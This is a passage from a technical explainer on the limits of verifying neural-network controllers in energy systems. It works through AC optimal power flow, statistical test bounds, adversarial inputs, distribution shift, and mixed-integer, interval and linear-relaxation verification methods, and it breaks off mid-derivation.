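# Why learned controllers in energy systems cannot be verified everywhere

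## What is a learned controller, and what would it mean to verify one?

An energy system is the equipment that produces, carries and uses energy, including power stations, solar panels, lines, transformers, batteries, and the heating and cooling systems in buildings. Controllers keep that equipment within its limits by turning measurements, such as a voltage or a room temperature, into commands, such as a new setting for a generator or a valve. The function from measurements to commands is called the policy. Traditionally, engineers wrote the policy by hand or had a computer work out each command by solving equations. In a learned controller, the policy is a neural network, a function whose numerical parameters come from training on data.

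Such a network returns a command for every input, and a wrong command can't be recognized from its number alone. Verifying the controller means proving mathematically that its commands keep the system within limits across a stated set of conditions. Ideally, that set is the whole operating range, meaning all the states and inputs the controller is meant to handle.

### What needs controlling, and how fast

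The US federal energy regulator's *Reliability Primer* (FERC, 2024) describes each large grid as essentially one machine with three functions. Generators make electricity, transmission lines move it in bulk, and distribution networks carry it to customers, who consume it the instant it is produced. Supply and demand therefore have to match continuously. North American grids run at a frequency of 60 cycles per second (60 Hz), which rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when supply runs short.

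*Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), from NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, gives the time scales of the several layers of control that act on frequency. The spinning mass of the generators resists any change in frequency over the first 12 seconds or so. Governors, the automatic speed controls on individual generators, work over roughly 10 to 60 seconds. Central dispatch software restores the balance within one to ten minutes, and bringing in reserves takes from ten minutes to hours. A governor is a very simple policy. Its command is proportional to the frequency error, and at a typical setting an error of 3 Hz produces a command for the generator's full output.

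Voltage is more local and varies from bus to bus, a bus being a point where lines, generators or loads connect. Engineers usually state it in per unit (pu), as a fraction of a base value, so 1.05 pu is 5% above nominal. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, count anything below 0.95 or above 1.05 pu in a distribution network as a violation, and note that strong midday sun can push buses with solar panels above the upper limit. One remedy is to adjust reactive power, which strongly affects voltage. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between source and load and does no net work. Different devices adjust it at different speeds. In the scheme of *Robust, Deep, and Reinforcement Learning for Management of Communication and Power Networks* (2022), capacitors change once per interval,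 while inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, change in every shorter slot within it. Emergency actions after a fault may have only tens of milliseconds, whereas room temperature drifts over minutes or hours.

Lines have limits too, because a line that carries too much current overheats. Choosing generator settings means respecting all of these limits at once, and the standard form of that problem is AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF). Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, write it as finding the cheapest generation such that

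- power balances at every bus, for both active and reactive power;
- every generator stays within its output limits;
- every bus voltage stays within its band;
- every line current stays below its rating.

The power flowing into a bus depends on products of voltages, so the equations are nonlinear and a solver has to approach the answer step by step. *GridSFM* (2026) reports that Ipopt, a widely used open-source solver, took 24 seconds and 103 iterations to solve a 2,000-bus test grid of Texas at nominal load. That is acceptable for one solution, but a study of possible faults or uncertain wind may need thousands, which is the main reason people want a faster substitute.

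### How a network becomes a policy

The networks in question are mostly built from ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies ReLU to each result:

z_next = ReLU(W z + b)

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the toy example f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3. Its graph is flat at 3 up to x = 0.5 and then climbs with slope 2. A large ReLU network is also made of linear pieces joined at kinks, but in many dimensions. Since each unit is either on or off, n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to inspect one at a time. The formula also accepts any real numbers as input and doesn't show where the training data stopped.

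Engineers can obtain the weights by imitation. They collect many inputs, use a solver or an existing controller to compute the right output for each, and adjust the weights until the network's outputs come close, typically by minimising the average squared error. *Learning Optimal Solutions for Extremely Fast AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) proposed this for dispatch because grid operators already solve AC-OPF throughout the day and so accumulate examples. The networks of Giraud and colleagues take the loads as input. One design outputs generator settings, and a conventional power-flow solver then computes the rest of the grid's state. The other outputs every bus voltage, and the remaining quantities are calculated from these by algebra. In both cases, the examples are a small fraction of the situations that could occur, as IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) points out.

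The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs no right answers. The policy acts on a simulated grid, a reward function scores each result, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total

J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where s is the state, a the command, R the reward, and γ a factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. For voltage control, R can simply be minus the distance from 1 pu. The E matters here: J is an average over simulated histories, and a policy can score well on it while breaking a limit in a few of them. Designers often add a penalty for violations, but then they have to weigh it. As Su and colleagues explain, too small a weight lets the policy ignore the limits and too large a weight makes it overcautious. Trial and error on a live grid would be dangerous, so nearly all of this training happens in simulators; buildings are the main exception,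 because the risk there is manageable.

How a network is used makes as much difference to verification as how it was trained. An AC-OPF network computes settings once: loads go in, settings come out, and the question is whether that single output is acceptable. A voltage controller works in a closed loop with the grid, where each command changes the voltage that the controller measures next. In the notation of Li and colleagues,

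xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

where x is the state, π the policy and f the behaviour of the physical system. An error at one step becomes part of the input at the next, and the policy can steer the grid into states that never came up in training.

### The three parts of a claim

A verification claim has the form "for every state in a set X, under plant model M, specification S holds." The plant model is the equations engineers assume for the physical system, and the specification is the precise condition the system must meet, such as every voltage staying between 0.95 and 1.05 pu. This form comes from ordinary software and chip verification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the inputs to a verifier as a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete case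 in which the property fails.

X typically contains infinitely many points. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine gives the example of a network that sorts operating points into safe and unsafe. A guarantee might cover every point with one generator between 0 and 200 MW, another between 0 and 100 MW, and the load between 0 and 300 MW, but it would not cover a load of 301 MW.

A correct proof can therefore miss a problem if X, M or S is defined too narrowly. Recent tests of grid "foundation models", neural networks trained on many grids in the hope that they will work on new ones, show how this could happen with each.

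In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) raised the load on a 2,000-bus grid to 1.31 times the base load, the highest level with an AC-OPF solution. One of their models, LUMINA, had trained only on loads up to 1.01 times the base. Its generator settings had 2.5 times less error than those of DC-OPF, a common linear approximation, at base load, but 16 times more at the highest load. A guarantee limited to the training loads would not have covered the stressed conditions in which an operator most needs one.

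M can become outdated or be wrong from the start. On a 118-bus grid, Jolotia and Pareek lengthened 12 lines by scaling up their electrical parameters. LUMINA does not take line resistance or reactance as input, so its output stayed the same while the correct settings changed. It was five times more accurate than DC-OPF with the original lines, but 1.8 times worse when the lines were six times longer. A sixfold increase is extreme, but smaller changes are routine. Utilities build lines and take them out for maintenance, and they sometimes hold incorrect data about them.

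A condition on cost alone would be a poor choice for S, even for a network meant to find cheap dispatch. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) reports tests of GridSFM, a 15-million-parameter model from Microsoft, on a synthetic Texas grid. After further training on 100 solved cases, the model's median cost was within 0.44% of the solver's. But the same predictions overloaded at least one line in 24.1% of cases, and power at the worst bus was typically out of balance by 89 MW, so the low cost was partly unachievable in practice.

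A set X that is too wide includes physically impossible states, and a plant model that is too wide allows impossible behaviour. Either one produces counterexamples that could never occur, and Seshia and colleagues warn that enough of these make verification useless in practice. Choosing the three parts is an engineering judgement that the proof cannot check.

### Proof, testing and checks during operation

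Testing runs the controller at a finite number of points. A failure shows that the controller violates the specification, but a pass covers only the point tested. Proof covers all of X at once, usually by computing bounds that hold throughout it. Runtime checking inspects states or commands as they arise and guarantees nothing in advance. Proof and runtime checking work well together. Seshia and colleagues suggest identifying assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the specification, then monitoring those assumptions during operation so that the system can detect when the proof no longer applies.

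A verifier is the software that attempts the proof. It is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either "proved" or "violated". Safety depends on soundness. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to find a proof of a true property, as *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes.

The toy function above shows how a verifier can fail to prove a true claim. Suppose the claim is that f(x) − x always exceeds 2.2 for x between 0 and 1. This is true, because the smallest value is 2.5, at x = 0.5. But a crude verifier that bounds the two terms separately finds only that f(x) is at least 3 and x is at most 1, so the difference is at least 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Even complete methods return "unknown" when they run out of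 time, so the tool that Li and colleagues describe has three possible results: verified, falsified and unknown. An "unknown" result is neither evidence of a fault in the controller nor a guarantee that the claim holds.

### What a solver reports and a network does not

A conventional solver has a basic runtime check built in. Ipopt, for example, starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the remaining error in the equations falls below a tolerance. If that never happens, it stops and reports that it did not converge, so the operator knows to do something else.

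Kemabonta and colleagues ran 500 scenarios on each of two synthetic grids. The solver Ipopt converged on 498 for Texas and 488 for South Carolina, while the learned model GridSFM returned a prediction for all 500 on both. GridSFM has an extra output meant to flag infeasible cases, but at the usual threshold of 0.5, no version of the model flagged either of the two Texas scenarios on which Ipopt failed to converge. For South Carolina, the original model flagged all 500 scenarios, and the versions with 100 and 1,000 extra training cases flagged none. The version with 10 extra cases flagged 10 of the 12 failures but also raised 311 false alarms.

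Jolotia and Pareek then raised the load to 10% above the highest level with an AC-OPF solution. No correct answer existed at that load, but GridSFM still produced settings. A power-flow solver again exposed the problem, failing to converge for 40% of them.

A solver can fail to converge even when a solution exists. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust AC-Optimal Power Flow* (2024) reports that a network sometimes found feasible settings that Ipopt missed, and that Ipopt sometimes found settings the network missed. A solver can also report convergence when its solution violates the grid's limits. In the tests by Kemabonta and colleagues, another solver, PIPS, reported success on 494 South Carolina scenarios, but 98.8% of the solutions they checked exceeded a line rating. Still, an imperfect warning tied to the grid's equations is much more useful than no warning, and a network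 on its own doesn't provide one.

### A one-bus example

The smallest useful closed loop has a single bus. Let x be its voltage deviation from nominal in per cent, so that x = 3 means 1.03 pu and x = −3 means 0.97 pu. An inverter at the bus adjusts its reactive power, and the command u is the amount, again in per cent, by which that adjustment lowers the voltage before the next measurement. The plant model is

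xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − uₜ

This is a one-bus version of the linearised feeder model in Su and colleagues, where a change in reactive power shifts the squared voltages in fixed proportion as long as active power stays constant. The policy is a network with two ReLU units:

u = 0.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(−x)

When x is positive, only the left-hand unit is on, and u = 0.5x. When x is negative, only the right-hand unit is on, and it contributes −0.5 × (−x), which is also 0.5x. So the network computes u = 0.5x for every x.

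## Why do good test results not show that a controller is right everywhere?

The two-unit network above is small enough to check by reading it. Each step halves the voltage deviation, and nobody needs to test it. Now add three more units:

u = 0.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 1000 [ReLU(x − 2.00) − 2 ReLU(x − 2.01) + ReLU(x − 2.02)]

The bracket is zero up to x = 2.00, rises to 0.01 at x = 2.01, and is zero again from x = 2.02 onward. The new policy therefore differs from the old one only between x = 2.00 and x = 2.02, where it pushes the voltage up sharply. At x = 2.01 the next deviation is about 11 per cent, or 1.11 pu. An engineer who tests every tenth of a per cent from −5 to 5 runs 101 tests, including one at 2.0 and one at 2.1, and gets the same output from both policies every time.

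Nobody would build the second network on purpose, but if those 101 points were the training examples, it would fit them as well as the first.

### Where a trained network's errors come from

Write f* for the function the engineer wants, and R(f) for the average squared gap between f and f* over all the situations the controller will meet. Let f_best be the closest function to f* that the chosen network can represent with any weights, f_data the representable function that fits the available examples best, and f_trained the one that training produces. Then

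R(f_trained) = R(f_best) + [R(f_data) − R(f_best)] + [R(f_trained) − R(f_data)]

The terms on the right are, in order, the approximation error, the finite-data error and the training error. A larger network reduces the approximation error, and more examples usually reduce the finite-data error. The training error depends on how well the optimiser adjusts the weights. It can be negative, because a network that fits its examples less closely sometimes does better on other inputs. In the one-bus case, the approximation error is zero because two units represent 0.5x exactly, and the spike is entirely finite-data error.

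Nobody can compute R, because nobody has the full distribution of future situations. Engineers estimate it from a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training. Performance on such unseen inputs is called generalisation. But R is an average, so even a perfect estimate of it wouldn't show where the errors are or how large the worst one is.

### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

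Papers on learned dispatch often cite the universal approximation theorem to justify using a neural network. In its usual form, the theorem applies to continuous functions on a closed, bounded set of inputs. For any such function and any positive tolerance ε, some network with enough units stays within ε of the function at every point of the set.

Verification needs an error bound that holds at every point, but the theorem only establishes that a network with such a bound exists. It gives no procedure for finding the weights and doesn't mention training data. *Learning Optimal Solutions for Extremely Fast AC Optimal Power Flow* states an error bound of this kind for AC-OPF, on the condition that the network is "optimally trained", which an engineer has no practical way to confirm. Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer (2025), in *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time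 domain simulation*, read the theorem as implying that error on the examples will be close to error on new samples from the same distribution, but that conclusion needs a separate statistical argument.

As for size, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *DeepOPF*, proved a floor on the approximation error. If the ideal dispatch curves somewhere, a ReLU network made of straight pieces can't match it exactly, and with L hidden layers of at most m units its mean squared error is at least

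c / (2m)^(4L)

where c depends on the curvature and on how the loads vary. With two layers of 64 units the denominator is about 7 × 10¹⁶, so the floor is almost certainly too low to matter. It also works in the wrong direction for safety, because it shows which networks are too small without showing which are large enough. Pan and colleagues chose their own network sizes by educated guesses and repeated tuning.

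### When the right command jumps

The theorem requires the target function to be continuous. Suppose instead that the ideal command g approaches a as the input rises towards some point p, and approaches b just beyond it, with a jump of size J = |a − b|. A ReLU network f is always continuous, because multiplying, adding and applying ReLU are all continuous operations. Its output on both sides of p therefore approaches the single value f(p). By the triangle inequality,

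|a − f(p)| + |f(p) − b| ≥ J

so at least one of the two distances is J/2 or more. On that side of p, the network's error comes as close to J/2 as one likes, or exceeds it. No amount of data, training or extra units changes this.

For example, suppose the one-bus grid has a reactor, a coil that lowers the voltage by 2% when switched on, instead of an inverter. The best command is "off" below x = 1 and "on" above it, so the best u jumps from 0 to 2, and a continuous network must be wrong by about 1 somewhere nearby. If the network's output climbs from 0 to 2 with a slope of 1,000, the faulty region is only 0.002 wide, so the average error is tiny. Rounding the output to on or off removes the in-between commands, but the reactor may then switch at the wrong x. That hardly matters here, because both choices leave a deviation of about 1% near x = 1, but it matters much more when one of them breaks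 a limit.

Commands that open and close power lines are also on-off. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026) gives an example with three load patterns, each totalling 100 MW. The cheapest arrangement keeps every line in service for one pattern and disconnects different lines for the other two.

Ordinary dispatch can also jump, even though generator output can be adjusted in small steps. In *Local Solutions of the Optimal Power Flow Problem*, Bukhsh, Grothey and colleagues (2013) studied a two-bus grid with one generator and one load, and gradually lowered the maximum voltage allowed at the load. Until the limit reached 1.035 pu, the cheapest solution kept the load voltage at or above 1.035. Just below that limit, the load voltage in the cheapest solution dropped by 0.059 pu to 0.976. A continuous neural network that takes the limit as an input must therefore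 be wrong by about 0.03 pu for some limits near 1.035. That error is over half of the 0.05 pu between nominal voltage and its usual limit. The load voltages in between are unavailable because they would take the generator's voltage below its minimum, though only by about 0.002 pu.

It is unclear how common this is. Pan and colleagues proved that the ideal dispatch is continuous in the load whenever the optimal solution is unique. For the linear approximation DC-OPF, *Worst-Case Sensitivity of DC Optimal Power Flow Problems* (2020) also finds it continuous under stated conditions. Bukhsh and colleagues started solvers from over 2,000 random points on each of eight standard test grids and found only one solution per grid, but several solutions appeared when they changed the loads or limits. On a 39-bus grid, halving the loads and slightly tightening the voltage limits was enough. Light load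 is ordinary on a grid built for peak demand, so finding only one solution in each standard case is only partly reassuring.

Narimani, Davis and Molzahn (2025), in *Certifying the Nonexistence of Feasible Paths Between Power System Operating Points*, studied whether the set of acceptable settings splits into separate pieces. They took two acceptable points with an unacceptable one between them, then tried to prove that an entire plane through the middle point contained nothing acceptable. When the proof succeeds, no safe path connects the two points. It succeeded for seven test cases with 3 to 118 buses, but was inconclusive for many standard ones.

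### When the examples disagree

Training data can also be spoiled when a load has several valid solutions. If a solver returns y₁ for half of the examples near some load and y₂ for the other half, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is their midpoint, which may violate the grid's limits. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DeepOPF-AL*, tested this on a 39-bus grid with two solutions per load, differing in cost by 30% on average. A network trained on an even mix of both missed the reactive load by 27.6% on average. When they also gave the network the solver's starting point, which determines the solution it reaches, the mismatch fell to 6.5%. The jump between solutions remains, however, because moving the starting point continuously at a fixed load must at some point switch the answer from one solution to the other.

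The choice of solver also affects the answer. *Two-Stage Homotopy Method to Incorporate Discrete Control Variables into AC-OPF* (2021) compares three solutions of one case, with costs from $536,000 to $584,000 and very different outputs for six large generators. One remedy is to generate the examples consistently. *Learning Hard Optimization Problems* (2021) always resolved ties between identical generators at the same bus in the same way, and found lower prediction errors and smaller violations. Another remedy is to learn a better-behaved function. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) trains its network to output the next adjustment towards a solution, and that adjustment is unique and continuous under mild assumptions.

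### How much a clean test proves

DeepOPF reports a typical test. Pan and colleagues drew each load at random within 10% of its usual value, solved 12,500 cases and kept 2,500 for testing. On grids of 30 to 2,000 buses, the network's settings met every limit in 99 to 100% of tests. A comparison network trained without penalties for broken limits did so in only 21 to 42%, so the test clearly separated a good network from a bad one.

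Suppose a controller does better still and passes 5,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.0006

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate might be zero. But a controller that issues a command every 4 seconds makes about 7.9 million decisions a year, and a rate of 0.0006 would mean about 4,700 failures. They need not be spread out, either: 4,700 consecutive decisions last just over five hours, about as long as one bad evening. To bring the bound down to one failure a year takes about 24 million clean tests. If each required an AC-OPF solution at the 24 seconds reported earlier for a 2,000-bus grid, that would be 18 years of computing on one machine. Many machines could share the work, so this is expensive rather than impossible.

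Testing a controller on every combination of loads is impossible. The widely used 118-bus test grid has 99 loads, and ten values for each make 10⁹⁹ combinations. A billion tests a second for a billion years would cover about 3 × 10²⁵ of them. The formula for the ideal dispatch also changes from one region of load values to another, depending on which limits are binding. *Optimal Power Flow Based on Physical-Model-Integrated Neural Network with Worth-Learning Data Generation* (2023) reports that the number of these regions is massive, so any finite sample is likely to miss some.

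Random sampling avoids the 10⁹⁹ problem in one sense, since the 0.0006 bound is the same for one load or 99. However, it can concentrate the tests in a small part of the range of possible loads. If 99 equal loads each vary independently by up to 10%, the highs and lows mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 0.6%. The tests would almost never include a hot afternoon that raises every load by 5%. To guard against this, Pan and colleagues also used a second data set based on Californian demand, in which loads rose and fell together by up to 40%. The network again met every limit in 99 to 100% of tests.

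### What happens between the test points

To conclude anything about an untested input, an engineer needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the slope never exceeds L in size, so that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|

With tests 0.1 apart, every x is within 0.05 of a tested point. Under the original one-bus policy, the next deviation is 0.5x, so the slope bound L is 0.5 and the result can differ from the nearest test by at most 0.025. The 101 tests and this bound prove that the next deviation stays below about 2.53 for every x between −5 and 5. For the policy with the spike, L is about 1,000, so the result could differ from the nearest test by up to about 50, and the tests give no useful bound.

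Tests alone can't establish the slope L, however many are run. According to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, the largest violation in a test set may not be the largest there is, and adding samples can't rule out a larger one. The largest violation found is only a lower bound on the worst case, and a proved upper bound can be far above it. With 99 loads, knowing L still isn't enough for this simple method, because the tests would have to cover a 99-dimensional grid.

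### Searching for bad inputs on purpose

An optimiser can search for the inputs on which a network does worst, instead of sampling at random. Parker (2026) did this in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* for CANOS-PF, a graph neural network, whose internal connections follow the layout of the grid. CANOS-PF predicts power flow by estimating the unknown voltages and reactive powers from the loads and the generators' outputs and voltages. It had about 7.5 million parameters and was trained on 48,600 solved cases of a 14-bus grid.

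Parker held the loads fixed and let the optimiser change only the generators' power and voltage, within their normal limits. One search maximised the gap between the network's prediction and the true power-flow solution. It found errors of up to 3.7 pu in reactive power and 0.08 pu in voltage. A second search started from training examples and looked for the smallest change that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage (at least 0.94 pu) when the true value was 0.90 pu or lower. It succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, mostly by changing one or two inputs. One attempt needed only a 0.04 pu change in a single generator's voltage. The mean squared error was about 0.0003 on the training data and 0.7 on the inputs the two searches found.

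These searches were local, so they may have missed worse inputs, and a failed search doesn't show that no bad input exists. Many of the bad inputs set generator voltages close to their lower limit, and Parker suggests adding more such cases to the training data. Operation near a limit is normal, because the cheapest dispatch often sits on the edge of what the limits allow, as *Learning Optimal Solutions for Extremely Fast AC Optimal Power Flow* observes. A program that used this network to look for cheap settings could therefore end up at such points without an attacker. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) reports similar weaknesses in controllers trained by reinforcement learning, based on case studies of voltage regulation and line switching.

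### When operation differs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model gets in use and those it was trained on. Arowolo and colleagues showed how much the kind of shift matters. They trained a network to predict how the generators on a 9-bus grid would behave for two seconds after a disturbance, using 10,000 simulations for training and another 1,000 for testing. They then ran 1,000 more from outside the training range. The training simulations changed generator power by up to 50% in either direction, while the outside ones cut it by 50 to 70%. The line outages in training affected four of the lines, and those in the outside simulations affected two others.

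| Disturbance | Largest error, test set | Largest error, outside cases | Voltage error, test set (pu) | Voltage error, outside cases (pu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power change, fixed starting state | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Power change, varied starting state | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Line outage, varied starting state | 0.01 | 4.22 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |

The network with the best test score did by far the worst on the outside cases. Its test error was low because the test used the same four outages it was trained on, but a new outage changes the equations that govern the grid. Further training on 100 examples of the new outages cut the error by a factor of about 100. But this requires knowing which outages will occur, and a large grid has too many possible outages to try them all. The 2,000-bus grid in DeepOPF has 3,693 branches, which gives 6.8 million possible pairs of simultaneous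 outages.

Graph networks can at least accept a changed grid as input. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trained some on intact grids and tested them with one line missing. Constraint violations grew, while the cost gap stayed comparable to the 3 to 4% gap of DC approximations. Such results may be good enough for a planning study, but they do not guarantee safety. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) confirms that transfer to grids of a different size is still an open problem.

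### How small errors build up

In a closed loop, a controller can also cause its own distribution shift. Suppose the one-bus policy imitates an expert that always commands 0.5x, but each command is too small by e. Then

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5 xₜ + e

and the accumulated effect is e + 0.5e + 0.25e + …, which never exceeds 2e. The loop absorbs the mistakes. If the multiplier were 1.1 instead of 0.5, the same mistake would add up to more than 1,100e after 50 steps.

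The examples may not show which multiplier the engineer will get. If the expert holds the voltage so well that every recorded state is x = 0 with command u = 0, the policies u = 0.5x and u = −0.1x both fit the data perfectly. The second policy multiplies any deviation by 1.1, so a disturbance of 0.01% grows past the 5% limit in 66 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that something similar can happen even when the system would settle down by itself and the expert is smooth and predictable. They built pairs of systems whose experts look too similar in the data for a learner to tell apart, although each expert's policy would destabilise the other system. Any smooth, deterministic imitator therefore does badly on at least one of the two systems, where its error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data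 by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their simulations, sending no command eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

This result covers the worst case and assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to commands. Grid engineers usually have a model, so they are in a better position. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain imitation works when the expert's data is spread widely enough around its usual path. Another remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, and add those answers to the training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) shows that with this method, called DAgger, mistakes grow only in proportion to time. On a grid, the learner would have to do this in a simulator. *Imitation Learning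 for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) recommends DAgger after training a network to imitate an expert's line-switching decisions. It suggests that unplanned outages, which its data left out, may have made the drift worse.

### What statistical guarantees do cover

A 95% bound from testing is also a mathematical guarantee. It holds for a network of any size and can be computed without access to the weights. If the tests run on real equipment, the bound doesn't depend on a plant model, unlike any formal proof. Related methods such as conformal prediction, which attaches a statistically calibrated error range to each output, share many of these strengths.

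The bound covers the average failure rate over the distribution that supplied the tests. It requires that the tests be independent and that the engineer not have used them to adjust the network. For a closed loop, checking 5,000 single commands on states from an expert's records doesn't cover the states that the policy itself creates. If each test is a full simulated day under the policy's control, 5,000 days without a failure support the much more useful claim that the policy fails on fewer than about one day in 1,670, provided the simulator is accurate and its days resemble real ones.

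A controller can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time in one kind of situation. Suppose severe storms make up 0.05% of operating time, a little over four hours a year, and the controller fails in all of them but nowhere else. Its failure rate is 0.0005, which is below the 0.0006 bound. A random set of 5,000 tests would contain no storms about 8% of the time, and the controller would then pass every test. An engineer who suspects that storms are a problem can run 5,000 storm tests to get a separate bound for them, but this only works for categories that someone has thought of and can simulate.

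## How can software bound what a network does over a whole range of inputs?

Verification software computes bounds that hold throughout a set of inputs X, so nobody has to think of storms in advance. The engineer first writes the specification as a margin F(x), which is negative wherever the controller violates the specification. For an upper voltage limit of 1.05 pu, F could be 1.05 minus the voltage. The controller meets the specification throughout X if the smallest value of F over X is zero or more. Software can find that minimum exactly, or it can prove a lower bound on F that is zero or more.

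In the one-bus example, take a single step from any deviation x between −1 and 1. With the original two-unit policy, the next deviation is

y = x − 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

The policy halves every deviation, so the true range of y is −0.5 to 0.5. The methods below estimate that range from the formula alone, as they would for a network too large to analyze by hand.

### Encoding each ReLU exactly

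A ReLU is either on or off, so an optimisation solver can represent it exactly with one extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Let z be the unit's input and a its output, and suppose z lies between l and h, with l below zero and h above it. The constraints are

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ h δ
- a ≤ z − l (1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z forces a = z. With δ = 0, the third becomes a ≤ 0, which forces a = 0. Engineers call these big-M constraints because l and h serve as the large constant, traditionally written M, that switches off a constraint when it shouldn't apply. A unit whose input can't change sign over X needs no δ. Everything else in the network is linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

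The one-bus example has two switches, δ₁ for ReLU(x) and δ₂ for ReLU(−x):

- δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0 requires x ≥ 0 and gives y = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1 requires x ≤ 0 and gives y = x + 0.5(−x) = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.
- The other two combinations allow only x = 0, where y = 0.

The answer is exact, but a network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers can often discard large groups of combinations at once, but not reliably enough for big networks. In experiments on image classifiers, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the running time of mixed-integer programming grew exponentially with the number of on-off variables.

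Their own tool uses an encoding without δ. It writes z = p − q and a = p, where p and q are both at least zero and their product is zero. At least one of them must therefore be zero, so a equals z when z is positive and is zero otherwise. Ipopt, the solver mentioned earlier for AC-OPF, can handle this form quickly. Each solution it returns is a real input with the network's real output, apart from a tiny numerical tolerance, so a solution that violates a claim disproves it. Ipopt can't prove a claim, because it only searches locally and may miss a violation.

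The mixed-integer encoding requires every function in the problem to be piecewise linear, but the power-flow equations are not, because they multiply voltages together. It also requires bounds l and h for every unit before the solver can start. Loose bounds are still correct, but they make it harder for the solver to rule out combinations early.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest way to get l and h is to push ranges through the network one layer at a time. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, take the top of the range for each term with a positive weight and the bottom for each term with a negative weight. The smallest value comes from the opposite choices. A ReLU then turns the range [l, h] into [max(0, l), max(0, h)]. For x in [−1, 1], the steps are:

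ReLU(x) is in [0, 1]

ReLU(−x) is in [0, 1]

u = 0.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(−x) is in [0 − 0.5, 0.5 − 0] = [−0.5, 0.5]

y = x − u is in [−1 − 0.5, 1 + 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]

The bound is correct but three times too wide. For y to reach 1.5, x would have to be 1 while the command was −0.5, but the policy only gives that command when x = −1. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as if they varied independently, which is also why the crude verifier failed in the earlier toy example. In a deep network, the excess width can build up from layer to layer.

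This matters even for a modest claim, such as that a deviation of up to 1% doesn't grow in one step. The policy easily satisfies that claim, but a bound of 1.5 can't prove it.

### Linear bounds and the backward pass

A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which is an example of a relaxation, a simpler set or function that encloses the true one. If the input z straddles zero, with l < 0 < h, the lines are

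α z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h (z − l) / (h − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (h, h). The graph bends upward between them, so it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the origin. If z can't change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line over the range and nothing is lost.

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the largest a that the big-M constraints allow is h (z − l) / (h − l), which is the upper line.

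Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced this kind of bound for general networks in 2018 under the name CROWN. Li and colleagues explain how the calculation runs backwards from the output. To get an upper bound:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line.
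3. Substitute the formula for the ReLUs' inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's own inputs remain.
5. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the resulting linear expression largest.

A lower bound uses the opposite lines in step 2 and the opposite ends in step 5.

In the one-bus example, both ReLU inputs range from −1 to 1, so l = −1 and h = 1. With a lower slope of 0.5, the lines are

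0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

In the formula for y, ReLU(x) has a negative weight and ReLU(−x) a positive one. The upper bound therefore uses the lower line for ReLU(x) and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

y ≤ x − 0.5(0.5x) + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5)

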